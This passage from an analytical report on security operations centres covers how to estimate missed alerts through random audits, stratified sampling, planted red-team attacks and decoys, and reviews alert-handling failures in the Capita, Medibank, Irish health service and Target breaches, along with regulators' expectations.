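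The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the estimate would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction because it had no confirmed misses. A single miss would have reduced the figure to 70%. An audit should therefore report a range as well as an estimate.

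### A random audit of unopened alerts

The employer leaves 3,770 alerts unopened each day. Suppose software picks 20 of them at random and analysts investigate each one as carefully as a high-ranking one. At 15 minutes an alert, this takes 300 of the team's 4,200 daily minutes, or about 7%. After 30 days, the team has audited 600 alerts.

If three of the 600 are real, the rate is 0.5%, which implies 19 missed true alerts a day, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 55. If we take the 36 true alerts that analysts open as given, the ranking puts about 65% of the true alerts above the cut-off, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

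If none of the 600 alerts is real, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.5%, which is again 19 a day. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that few attacks were missed. Even with 17 true alerts in the unopened queue each day, about one monthly audit in 15 would find none of them by chance.

The audit also causes the team to miss some attacks, because analysts no longer have time to open the 20 lowest-ranked alerts above the cut-off. Over a month, about 23 of those unopened alerts would have been true, while the audit finds about three. That trade is reasonable for a month or two if the employer has no idea how good its ranking is, but the employer may not want to make it every month.

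More auditing narrows the range slowly. After four months at the same pace, finding 12 true alerts among 2,400 audited would give the same estimate of 19 a day, with an interval of about 10 to 33. By then the detection rules may have changed, so the four-month average may not describe the current queue.

An organisation with fewer attacks learns less from audits. If the same queue held only one true unopened alert a week, 600 audits would have about a 2% chance of finding any. If they found none, the upper limit would still be 19 a day, which is too high to be of much use. The organisation would do better to spend the time on planted attacks.

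### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

If the ranking works well, most of the missed true alerts are just below the cut-off. The employer can split the unopened queue into two parts by rank and audit ten alerts a day from each.

| Part of the queue | Alerts a day | True alerts a day | Audited in 30 days | True alerts the audit should find | Daily misses each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
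| Ranks 281 to 1,120 | 840 | 12 | 300 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Ranks 1,121 to 4,050 | 2,930 | 5 | 300 | 0.5 | 9.8 |

The estimate then has to scale up each part separately:

missed true alerts a day = 840 × (finds in the upper part / 300) + 2,930 × (finds in the lower part / 300)

The team found four attacks in the upper part and one in the lower part, which gives an estimate of 21 missed attacks a day. Treating all five as coming from one random sample of 600 would give 31, which is too high because the team sampled more heavily where attacks were more common.

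The split should find nearly twice as many true alerts as a plain random audit, about five instead of three. The estimate improves by less. Its standard error, a measure of how much it varies by chance, falls from 10.3 alerts a day to 9.0. A plain random audit would need to check 30% more alerts to do as well. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower part, where each true alert found adds ten to the estimated total. Auditing only the upper part would hide that uncertainty without reducing it.

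The same approach works for other groups. The employer could sample a few alerts from every detection rule, much as Sophos samples from every kind of alert, so that it also checks rules whose alerts always rank low. It should also audit alerts that analysts closed. Analysts close about 248 alerts a day, four of them true, so five audits a day should find two or three wrong dismissals a month.

### Mistakes by the auditors

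When almost every audited alert is harmless, the auditors' own false positives can greatly inflate the estimate. In the Dutch experiment with interns, each group wrongly escalated three of 56 harmless alerts. At that rate, auditors would call about 32 of the 597 harmless alerts real. Counting these with the three real ones would raise the estimate from 19 missed alerts a day to 220. A second person should therefore investigate every alert that an auditor calls real before it is included in the estimate.

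Missed attacks are harder to correct, because nobody looks again at an alert that the auditor has also closed. Auditors should at least not see the first verdict, since seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts in Bono's trial much more likely to miss a malicious email. Mixing unopened, analyst-closed and machine-closed alerts in one list, without their ranks, also helps because the auditor can't tell where an alert came from.

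The list should also contain some alerts from past attacks, with the dates and names changed. Otherwise only about one alert in 200 would be real, which is below the rate at which the students in the email experiment did worst. The employer can also use the old attacks to measure what share of real attacks the auditors recognise. If they recognise 16 out of 20, the employer should divide its estimate of 19 by 0.8, which gives about 24.

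Another bias arises when the audit is less thorough than the original investigations. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test. The researchers used a different standard for the other 74. If patients with abnormal scans get the better test and the others get a weaker one, the scan looks more accurate than it is. A SOC makes this mistake if it spends an hour confirming a high-priority alert and five minutes on an audited one.

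Some attacks become apparent only later. The payroll clerk's sign-in may look harmless until the next month's salary goes to a stranger's account. It's worth investigating audited alerts at once, in case an attack is still under way, and checking the same accounts again a month later.

### Alerts that an AI agent closed

An audit of an agent's closures works the same way, but it reveals less as the agent gets better. Suppose the employer lets the simplest agent from the last section read everything below the cut-off, and it forwards ten of the 17 true alerts. It then closes 3,756 alerts a day, seven of them true. An audit of 600 closures over a month should find about one true alert, and about a third of such audits would find none.

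Cronin and Vickers reach a similar conclusion about medical screening, which is designed to produce few false negatives. They simulated a study of 5,000 people in which 10% received the definitive test. The true AUROC of the screening test was 0.75, but the corrected estimate ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 across five repetitions with the same people.

The employer can also estimate an agent's miss rate by running it silently on the alerts that analysts open and comparing its verdicts with theirs. In 30 days, analysts recognise 960 true alerts. If the agent would have closed 29 of those, its miss rate is 3%, with an interval of about 2% to 4%. The interval is somewhat too narrow because several alerts may come from one attack.

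This takes no analyst time, provided the analysts can't see what the agent concluded. But it covers only attacks that ranked high and that analysts recognised. An agent could do well on those and badly on faint attacks that ranked lower, so the random audit is still necessary.

### From missed alerts to missed attacks

The 19 alerts missed each day may represent fewer than 19 missed attacks, because one attack can raise several alerts. An attack that raises four alerts escapes only if the team misses all four. Suppose the team misses each alert with a probability of 34%, the rate at which the interns without a fixed process dismissed attack alerts. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all four is 0.34⁴, or 1.3%.

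They're unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 30% of attacks use methods whose alerts the team misses 90% of the time, because the rules behind them are noisy and rank low. For the other 70% of attacks, it misses 10% of alerts. The average miss rate per alert is still 34%, but the chance that an attack escapes entirely is

0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.1⁴ = 19.7%

That is 15 times the figure for independent misses, and an audit that counted only alerts could not tell the two situations apart.

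Earlier sections give mixed evidence on whether an attack's other alerts will expose it after one is wrongly closed. When Sophos' model wrongly closed alerts, other alerts exposed most of the attacks behind them, but Gemini 4, with no limit on what it could close, missed 31% of Canale's detected attack cases entirely. Two alerts from one attack often share the same misleading context, so a model or an analyst who closes one tends to close the other for the same reason.

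For each true alert found in an audit, the team should look for other alerts from the same attack and check whether anyone acted on them. If someone did, the missed alert may only have delayed the response. To estimate how many attacks were missed entirely, the team also has to correct for the sample being more likely to include attacks with many unopened alerts. A true alert from an attack with four unopened alerts should count as a quarter of an attack.

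A detected attack may still count as missed if the detection comes too late. If an analyst opens an alert after the intruder has copied the payroll database, the organisation has detected the attack but hasn't prevented the damage.

### Intezer's missed threat a week

The security company Intezer claims that a typical organisation misses about one real threat a week because nobody investigates its low-severity alerts. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) bases this claim on more than 25 million alerts from Intezer's customers. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert labelled low-severity or informational. Schonberg estimates that this amounts to around 50 threats a year for an organisation with about 450,000 alerts a year.

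The 1% is a share of incidents, not of alerts. The Hacker News confuses the two when it describes "roughly 54 real threats" as 1% of 450,000 alerts, since 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. For 54 to be 1% of incidents, the organisation would need about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, or 15 a day. That is possible, since it would be 1.2% of alerts, but neither article gives the number of incidents.

Schonberg's figure for computers and servers has a similar problem. It first appears as the share of incidents that began with low-severity alerts (nearly 2%), and later as the share of low-severity alerts that were real incidents (1.9%). With 100,000 such alerts a year, the second version would mean 1,900 incidents, or about 37 a week, from these machines alone.

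If only 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert at the two lowest severity levels, the severity labels work quite well. A team that ignored those two levels and opened every other alert would see the start of almost every attack. The claim of one missed threat a week also assumes that no team ever opens a low-severity alert and that the attack never triggers a more serious one later.

"Confirmed" mostly means that Intezer's own product reached the verdict, since the product passes fewer than 2% of alerts to a person. The Hacker News reports that the product is 98% accurate. With a 2% error rate, it would reach 9,000 wrong verdicts a year among 450,000 alerts, 180 times the 50 missed threats that Intezer claims to have found. Depending on which alerts the product gets wrong, the true number of missed threats could be close to zero or far above 50.

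The memory scans are better evidence. Intezer scanned the memory of running machines in 82,000 cases and found 2,600 active infections. In 51% of those, the endpoint software had marked the threat as resolved. An organisation's records would list each of these as a successful block, so an audit should include some of the machines that the software marked as clean. But neither article explains how Intezer chose which machines to scan. The tools it found in memory also include Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike, which hired security testers use too.

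Schonberg works in product marketing at Intezer, which sells a service that investigates every alert. A company can check the claim by auditing a random sample of its own low-severity alerts, without using Intezer's verdicts to decide which are real.

### Planting attacks to find what raised no alert

An audit of alerts cannot find the 20 attack events a day that the employer's detectors never flagged. To estimate such misses, the employer has to plant its own attacks and see which ones raise an alert. A planted attack starts as real activity on a real machine, unlike the fake alerts that test analysts' attention. For example, someone might sign in from abroad at night to a test account in the payroll department, create a mail rule that hides replies from the bank, and download dummy payslips.

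If the employer plants 50 attack events and the detectors flag 40, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%. Real attacks raise 80 true alerts a day, so there would be about 100 attack events a day, of which about 20 would go undetected, with a range of 9 to 41. In practice the range is wider, because the employer also has to estimate the number of true alerts.

The larger uncertainty is whether the planted attacks resemble real ones. Staff usually plant techniques they know, and the detection rules cover many of them. If a fifth of the employer's real attack events were of unfamiliar types and the detectors flagged only 17% of those, as in Canale's simulation, about 39 events a day would go undetected instead of 20.

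*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes planted attacks at a US critical infrastructure organisation. CISA's red team carried out the attacks at the organisation's request to test its defences. The exercise lasted about three months. The team first tried to stay hidden, and later took 13 actions meant to provoke a response. CISA lists these actions in 12 entries, which fall into three groups of four according to what the organisation reported.

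| Reported response | Planted actions |
|---|---|
| Staff responded | Mapping all users and computers; sending out 1 GB of data; traffic from a workstation to an outside machine; simulated ransomware |
| Only software responded | Locking out several administrators; creating a local administrator on a workstation; the same on a server; running known malware on a domain controller |
| No response | Scanning for open services; creating a domain administrator; using an administrator's account to run programs on other machines; traffic from a domain controller to an outside machine |

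A domain controller is a server that manages an organisation's accounts and passwords, so malware on one should have led to an urgent investigation even though the endpoint software removed the file. The response to the ransomware depended on users reporting it. Two of the nine who saw it did, and staff then identified every affected machine. Five others probably just restarted their computers.

Nobody noticed when the red team added a domain administrator, because someone had disabled the alert for it. After the organisation switched the alert back on, the red team repeated the action and the alert appeared. A planted attack exposes this kind of gap in one attempt, while an audit could miss it for years because a disabled rule produces no alerts to sample.

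The table may understate the response, because the red team couldn't see everything the organisation did. But the defenders already knew that a red team was on their network, which probably made them more alert than usual.

### What red teams got past

A red-team exercise simulates a whole attack, including the intruder's efforts to avoid attention. CISA has published reports on several, and in the five below the team gained control of the system that manages the organisation's accounts.

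| Exercise | Organisation | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Large infrastructure operator | Nothing |
| 2023 | Federal agency | Nothing that the SOC pursued in five months |
| Published 2024 | Infrastructure organisation | Much of the activity on Linux machines, after CISA reported the way in |
| Published 2026 | Government services organisation | Nothing |
| Published 2026 | Water utility | The first break-in, within 2 to 20 minutes, and some later activity |

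CISA (2023) describes the organisation its red team tested in 2022 as having a mature security posture. The organisation still detected none of the team's activity, even when the team tried to trigger a response.

Several of the misses at the federal agency involved activity that software or staff had already noticed. CISA reports that the endpoint software quarantined some of the team's tools, including the program that gave the team its first foothold through a phishing email, but the agency didn't always check those alerts as part of its daily routine. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour without telling the SOC. The detectors also failed when a bug caused one of the team's tools to send 8 GB of traffic in a single afternoon and no product flagged it as unusual.

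Similarly, the 2024 organisation's endpoint software stopped the team's phishing attempt and raised an alert, but nobody read it. Misses are not independent because they share causes like these. If nobody looks at alerts from the endpoint software, an attack that raises ten of them is no easier to catch than an attack that raises one.

The two exercises published in August 2026 come closest to a comparison. CISA ran them at the same time and, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), with nearly identical methods. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that endpoint tools at the government services organisation raised alerts but defenders didn't respond. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) notes that one of the two organisations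 learned of the attack only when CISA told it afterwards.

The security blog Breached.Company (2026) reports CISA's explanation that thousands of false positives obscured the team's activity. Analysts also had to use several disconnected tools and had little authority to escalate a suspicion. At the water utility, staff cut off the affected machines so quickly that CISA had to give the team a foothold before it could continue.

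Breached.Company concludes that the difference had almost nothing to do with the tools each organisation had bought. The account is consistent with that conclusion, but a comparison of two organisations can't confirm it, because they differed in the number of false positives, the layout of their tools and the authority of their analysts, and probably in other ways.

The five exercises don't give a miss rate either. Three of the five SOCs noticed essentially nothing, but CISA chose which exercises to publish, and its teams are more skilled than most criminals. An organisation learns more from its own exercise if it goes through the red team's log afterwards. For each step, staff can check whether it raised an alert, where the alert ranked, and who closed it and why.

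### Hunting and decoys

Threat hunting means searching logs for signs of an attack without waiting for an alert. A hunter might list every country from which each payroll account signed in last year and check the ones that appear only once. In the exercise that CISA published in 2024, defenders found the team on an important management server because someone was using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long periods.

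Hunting can also give a rough estimate of recall. If hunters find ten attacks in a year and the detectors had already flagged six, recall is about 60%, although with only ten cases it could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

This method probably overstates how well the detectors work, because hunters search the same logs as the detectors and tend to look for familiar things. At the federal agency, defenders identified one of the red team's tools and wrote search patterns for it. The patterns matched several similar files but nothing from the other six systems the team was using to control machines.

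A decoy is an account, file or server that has no legitimate use, such as a document called "payroll passwords" that contains the login for a fake account. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to use that account, almost any attempt deserves an investigation, and the base rate is no longer a problem. CISA's team at the federal agency found a real file of administrators' passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. If that file had been a decoy, using the passwords would have triggered an alert, which would have exposed the team if somebody had read it.

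Each time an intruder touches a decoy, staff can test the detectors by checking whether any of them had raised an alert earlier. But decoys only catch intruders who look around. Someone who has the payroll clerk's password and wants only the bank details that the clerk can change may never come across one.

### Attacks that somebody else discovers

An organisation sometimes learns about an attack from the police, a supplier or the attackers themselves. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases the attackers' share was 44%, because ransomware attackers want the victim to know about the attack.

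The 48% figure can't be read as the share of attacks that SOCs miss, because it covers only intrusions serious enough for someone to call in Mandiant. This leaves out most of the attacks that a SOC stops in the first hour, which makes SOCs look worse than they are, but also those that nobody has discovered, which makes them look better. The share of intrusions that organisations found themselves rose from 43% in 2024, which may reflect better monitoring or just a different mix of cases.

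Time to discovery has the same limitation, because it leaves out intruders who haven't been found. Mandiant's median is 14 days overall and 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. An article on longform.social about Mandiant's report puts the median at nine days when the organisation found the intrusion and 25 when an outsider did. Outsiders mostly report intrusions that the organisation hasn't already found, so the longer median doesn't show that they are slow.

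An outside report is most useful to a single organisation as a ready-made test case. Staff can trace the attack back to its first event, then check whether that event raised an alert and what happened to the alert. This works only if the records still exist. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for 90 days. Alerts and verdicts take up far less space than the logs behind them, so an organisation can keep them for several years even if it has to delete the logs.

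## Breaches in which alerts were raised and not acted on

Investigators of large breaches often find that software raised an alert while there was still time to stop the attack. Official or commissioned accounts describe in some detail what happened to the alerts in four breaches, at the British outsourcing company Capita, the Australian health insurer Medibank, Ireland's public health service and the US retailer Target.

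### Capita's 58-hour wait

A SOC can detect an attack, open the alert and judge it correctly, but still respond too late. If it succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first three steps, it correctly identifies 73% of attacks. If it then responds in time to 90% of those, it stops 66% of all attacks.

The best-documented example is the Capita breach, for which the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the company £14 million (*Penalty Notice*, 2025).

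| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22nd, 07:52 | An employee unintentionally downloads a malicious script |
| 22nd, 08:00 | Endpoint software raises a "P2", or high, alert, the second of four levels |
| 22nd, about 08:50 | The SOC receives a further alert about a missed response target |
| 22nd, 12:21 | The attacker uses a domain administrator's account on another machine |
| 23rd, 13:06 | Endpoint software detects malware collecting passwords on the first laptop |
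| 24th, 18:07 | The SOC isolates the laptop |
| 29th, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out |
| 31st, 00:22 | The attacker starts deploying ransomware |

Capita's target was to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. By the time it isolated the compromised laptop, the attacker had controlled an administrator's account for more than two days and no longer needed the laptop. The attacker stole data about 6,656,037 people.

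Better ranking would probably not have prevented this. No P1 alerts were open at the time, so this alert wasn't waiting behind any of higher priority. Putting it first among the P2 alerts might have helped, but another P2 alert would have waited longer. The ICO argues that the software should have raised the alert to P1 once it found QakBot and Cobalt Strike, two tools that often precede ransomware. That might have drawn attention, but Capita didn't meet its response target for any priority level in the six months before or after the attack.

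From November 2022 to March 2023, Capita's SOC answered only 19% to 29% of P2 alerts on time each month, and it often had one analyst per shift. Capita told the regulator that the SOC was dealing with far more alerts than usual, and the daily number of P2 alerts had doubled compared with the previous six months. But the SOC answered a smaller share on time in December and January, when there were fewer alerts.

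In the simple queueing model used earlier, even a very busy analyst would almost never take 58 hours to reach an alert. At 15 minutes per alert, a lone analyst who reaches a quarter of alerts within an hour is busy about 94% of the time and takes about four hours on average to reach an alert. Either the SOC had more work than it could ever finish or somebody lost track of the alert. The second explanation is plausible because staff checked the status of incidents by hand.

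The ICO concludes that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have confined the attacker to one device. This is a reasonable inference from the administrator login at 12:21, although the attacker must have gained control of that account slightly earlier.

The employer's analysts recognise 32 true alerts a day. If they responded as slowly as Capita's SOC did in March 2023, they would respond to only eight of those within an hour. Even an hour is too long for some attacks. The intruder in the payroll clerk's account downloaded the payslips 19 minutes after signing in.

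### Medibank's mailbox

Australia's privacy regulator sued Medibank in 2024. The account in OAIC's *Concise Statement* (2024) consists of allegations, not findings by a court.

In August 2022, someone stole a Medibank administrator's password from the home computer of a contractor's employee. Medibank's remote-access system required only a password, so the attacker could log in. Around 24 and 25 August, endpoint software raised several alerts about the attacker's activity and sent them to a security team's email address. The regulator alleges that neither Medibank nor its service provider properly triaged or escalated the alerts.

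More alerts followed over the next seven weeks and, according to the regulator, were not acted on either. Meanwhile, the attacker copied about 520 GB of data, including names, passport numbers and health claims. On 11 October, the security team triaged a high-severity alert about changes to files needed to exploit a known vulnerability, and Medibank called in incident responders the same day. Five days later, one of the responders' analysts noticed that large amounts of data had left the network.

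The filing doesn't give the severity of the August alerts. Medibank acted within a day once its staff had triaged a high-severity alert, so ranking or routing the earlier ones better might well have helped. But ranking can't help if it's unclear who has to read the mailbox. Medibank had 13 full-time IT security staff and an outside provider, and either group could have assumed that the other was reading it.

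### Ireland's health service

In Ireland, staff and suppliers read several of the warnings but misunderstood them. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, commissioned PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) after ransomware spread through its network. The table is based on PwC's timeline, except for the 7 May entry, which comes from *Lessons Learned HSE Attack*, a summary by the US health department (HHS).

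| Date in 2021 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike and the password-stealing tool Mimikatz on one workstation | The software only monitors, so it blocks nothing |
| 7 May | Antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike on six servers | HSE takes no adequate action |
| 10 May | A hospital's antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike on two systems | The hospital's security provider calls the risk low |
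| 12 May | HSE's security provider reports alerts on two servers and asks for full scans | HSE runs the scans |
| 12 May | Another hospital asks HSE about two suspicious network addresses | HSE wrongly concludes the next day that the hospital is the source |
| 13 May | HSE's provider reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The security team asks for the servers to be restarted |

At about 01:00 on 14 May, the attacker launched the ransomware. HSE switched off all its IT systems and was still recovering four months later.

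When the hospital asked, it was told its risk was low because its provider believed the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but PwC found that the software had failed to quarantine the files. Even a successful quarantine would not have shown how the attacker got in. Restarting servers was also a poor remedy, because attackers commonly install malware that survives a restart, as this attacker had done on the first workstation in March.

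HSE had five weeks to investigate the March alert, as PwC's timeline shows no significant activity by the attacker between 1 April and 6 May. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* quotes PwC's description of the attacker's actions as "noisy and unstealthy". But HSE had only about 15 full-time equivalent staff in cybersecurity roles for more than 70,000 devices, and PwC found that they lacked the expertise their jobs required. Ordering the alerts better would have helped little, because the staff didn't know what Cobalt Strike meant.

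Two other organisations noticed the same attacker that week and responded differently from HSE. The hospital that asked about the addresses brought in incident responders, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. The Department of Health, warned by its security provider on 13 May, contacted the national cybersecurity agency and had endpoint software installed on most of its machines. The attacker didn't run the ransomware at the hospital, and the new software blocked it on nearly all of the department's systems. Both organisations differed from HSE in size and equipment, which limits the comparison, but their responses show that an organisation could still stop the attack a day before the ransomware ran.

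### Target's urgent alerts

The account of Target's breach is the weakest of the four. The US Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), relying on press coverage and outside analyses because Target hadn't finished its own investigation.

The attackers reportedly entered Target's network on 12 November 2013 with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the tills to copy card details. On 30 November, they put more malware on a server to move the data out. Antivirus software had detected malicious behaviour involving that server around 28 November. FireEye, a separate detection product, raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed the server malware and again when they updated it on 2 and 3 December.

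Data started leaving the network on 2 December, so Target's security team had about two days after FireEye's first alert to prevent the theft, but it didn't react. Target learned of the breach on 12 December from the Department of Justice and removed most of the malware three days later. The attackers had taken details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

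FireEye's alert was urgent but had the generic name "malware.binary". The Senate staff suggest that analysts could have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. In that case, analysts saw the alert and dismissed it, but the report doesn't establish that anybody opened it. A name that mentioned card data, or a note that two products had flagged the same server, would have given an analyst more reason to investigate.

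### Which step failed

| Breach | Priority of the first known alert | Time until staff acted on the attack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Not given; later ones urgent | 17 days | Unopened or dismissed |
| Ireland's health service | Not given | 44 days | No investigation in March, misjudged in May |
| Medibank | Not given | About 47 days | Alleged failure to triage or escalate |
| Capita | High | 58 hours | Late response |

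At Capita and Target, alerts had a high priority and still got no timely response. None of the four accounts shows that an alert went unopened because it was ranked too low. A team that spends its whole budget on better ranking could therefore still suffer any of these breaches.

Published accounts of breaches don't show that low-ranked alerts are safe to ignore, because investigators and journalists are more likely to write about an urgent alert that an organisation ignored than about an informational one that nobody could reasonably have opened. They may also never find the early, low-ranked alerts, especially if the organisation has deleted its logs.

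### Whether automatic blocking would have helped

The Capita breach is the strongest case for automatic blocking. Isolating the laptop at 08:00 would have cut off the attacker's access through it more than four hours before the administrator login. Mistakenly isolating it would have left one employee without a laptop until somebody reconnected it, so the block would have been worthwhile even on fairly weak evidence.

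Capita told the regulator that its endpoint software had stopped the malicious script at once. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) mentions "some immediate automated action", but the penalty notice notes that Capita's earlier answers hadn't included this. The script had already downloaded QakBot and Cobalt Strike, so stopping it would not have contained the attack. The SOC couldn't isolate the laptop automatically, although the product's data sheet advertised single-click quarantine.

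Isolating a machine on every P2 alert could still have been a mistake. The published notice omits how many such alerts Capita got each day, and isolating hundreds of laptops would have disrupted the company, whose SOC had no staff to spare for reconnecting them. A rule to isolate only ordinary laptops with suspected malware downloads would have covered this case with less disruption.

At Ireland's health service, blocking on 31 March would have affected one workstation. In May the alerts concerned servers, and isolating the wrong one could have cut off access to patient records or laboratory results. The health service lost access to all of them when it shut down its systems, so isolating a few servers early would have been worth considerable risk. Blocking might not have removed the attacker, though. The software at one hospital had tried to quarantine Cobalt Strike and failed. At the hospital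 that escaped the ransomware, the software deleted malware from several systems, but staff also changed passwords and firewall settings.

Target could have let FireEye delete the malware automatically but had turned that option off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) quotes a Reuters story in which two experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because false detections could halt email and web traffic. That was a serious risk for a retailer in the weeks before Christmas. Deletion would have delayed the theft, but the attackers had been inside for more than two weeks and had updated their malware twice in three days, so they might have come back with a version that FireEye didn't recognise. Deletion would have helped most if somebody had used the delay to investigate.

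Medibank's natural response would have been to disable the stolen account. At worst, one help desk worker would have lost access for a while. But Medibank would have had to act quickly, because the attacker also obtained other credentials around 25 August. The regulator's filing doesn't describe the content of the August alerts, so it is unclear whether they were precise enough to justify disabling the account.

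### Ignored alerts that did no harm

These four cases can't show how dangerous it is to ignore an alert, because all four ended in a breach, and nobody commissions a review when an organisation ignores an alert and nothing happens.

The employer leaves nearly 1.4 million alerts a year unopened, about 99.5% of them harmless. Suppose an attack that raised some of the others leads to a breach, and a regulator investigates. The detectors flag 80% of attack events, so an attack with ten events will almost certainly have raised several alerts, and any that analysts didn't open will look like an obvious warning in hindsight. Investigators would find such alerts after nearly every breach at a company with decent detectors, whether its analysts were careless or just couldn't open every alert.

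According to *Target ignored its own warning system*, hackers who breached the retailer Neiman Marcus set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored because they took them for false positives. This figure, too, can't be judged without knowing how many similar alarms were harmless. One noisy rule that fires on the same program all day could produce thousands of alarms.

Capita's monthly response rates are better evidence of poor practice than the single alert that preceded the breach, because they cover all its P2 alerts. The SOC had been answering most of these late for months. Presumably most of the delays did little harm, which may be why the problem lasted. Managers knew about it. They received a proposal for more funding in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack.

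The record also contains few successes to compare with the failures, because a SOC that opens an alert and isolates a laptop rarely gets a public report. The Irish Department of Health is an exception only because the same attacker succeeded elsewhere. This section also leaves out breaches in which software raised no alert, such as the four stolen-account attacks at the supercomputing centre.

### What regulators expect

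UK data protection law requires security measures appropriate to the risk but sets no deadline for a security operations centre to respond to an alert. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) therefore measured Capita against the company's own one-hour target. Capita objected that the target was an internal goal, deliberately set high, and not a legal or contractual duty. The ICO replied that it could consider a company's internal measures when deciding whether that company's security was adequate.

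This could tempt companies to set easier targets. But the ICO also compared Capita's target with those of 16 other SOC services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours for comparable alerts and averaged just over an hour. A two-day target would clearly be outside that range. Even a SOC that meets the one-hour average may be too slow, since CrowdStrike reports a breakout time of 29 minutes.

The ICO considers three analysts per shift typical for an organisation of Capita's size. In a footnote, it gives three to five for a SOC with about 200 alerts a day, citing "sources such as" SANS and the professional association ISACA without naming a study. If three analysts each worked seven hours on each of three daily shifts, they would have about 19 minutes per alert, close to the employer's 15. The ICO's figure is plausible as a rough guide, but the number of analysts needed depends on how much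 of the work software does.

The ICO also faulted Capita for checking incidents by hand and for using software that didn't raise an alert's priority when more evidence arrived. It rejected cost as an excuse, partly because Capita more than doubled its analysts per shift after the attack. The ICO originally proposed fines totalling £45 million. Capita admitted the infringements as part of a settlement and agreed not to appeal, so no court has tested the ICO's reasoning.

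The Australian regulator, the OAIC, considers it reasonable for Medibank to have a first review of every alert from its endpoint software, written rules for escalation, and regular checks of the reviewers' work. Reviewing every alert is harder to reconcile with a cut-off. Medibank could have adopted all the listed measures or a sufficient combination of them, so not every company has to open every alert. But an organisation that leaves endpoint alerts unopened should be ready to explain why, ideally with results from random audits. It is unclear whether an AI agent's reading would count as a first review.

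The EU's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets security requirements under the NIS2 directive for companies such as cloud providers and managed security services. It calls for monitoring that is automated where feasible and minimises both false positives and false negatives. Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A company can reduce both with better detectors or more context, and it can document why it chose its threshold. Its evidence on false negatives has to come from audits and planted attacks.
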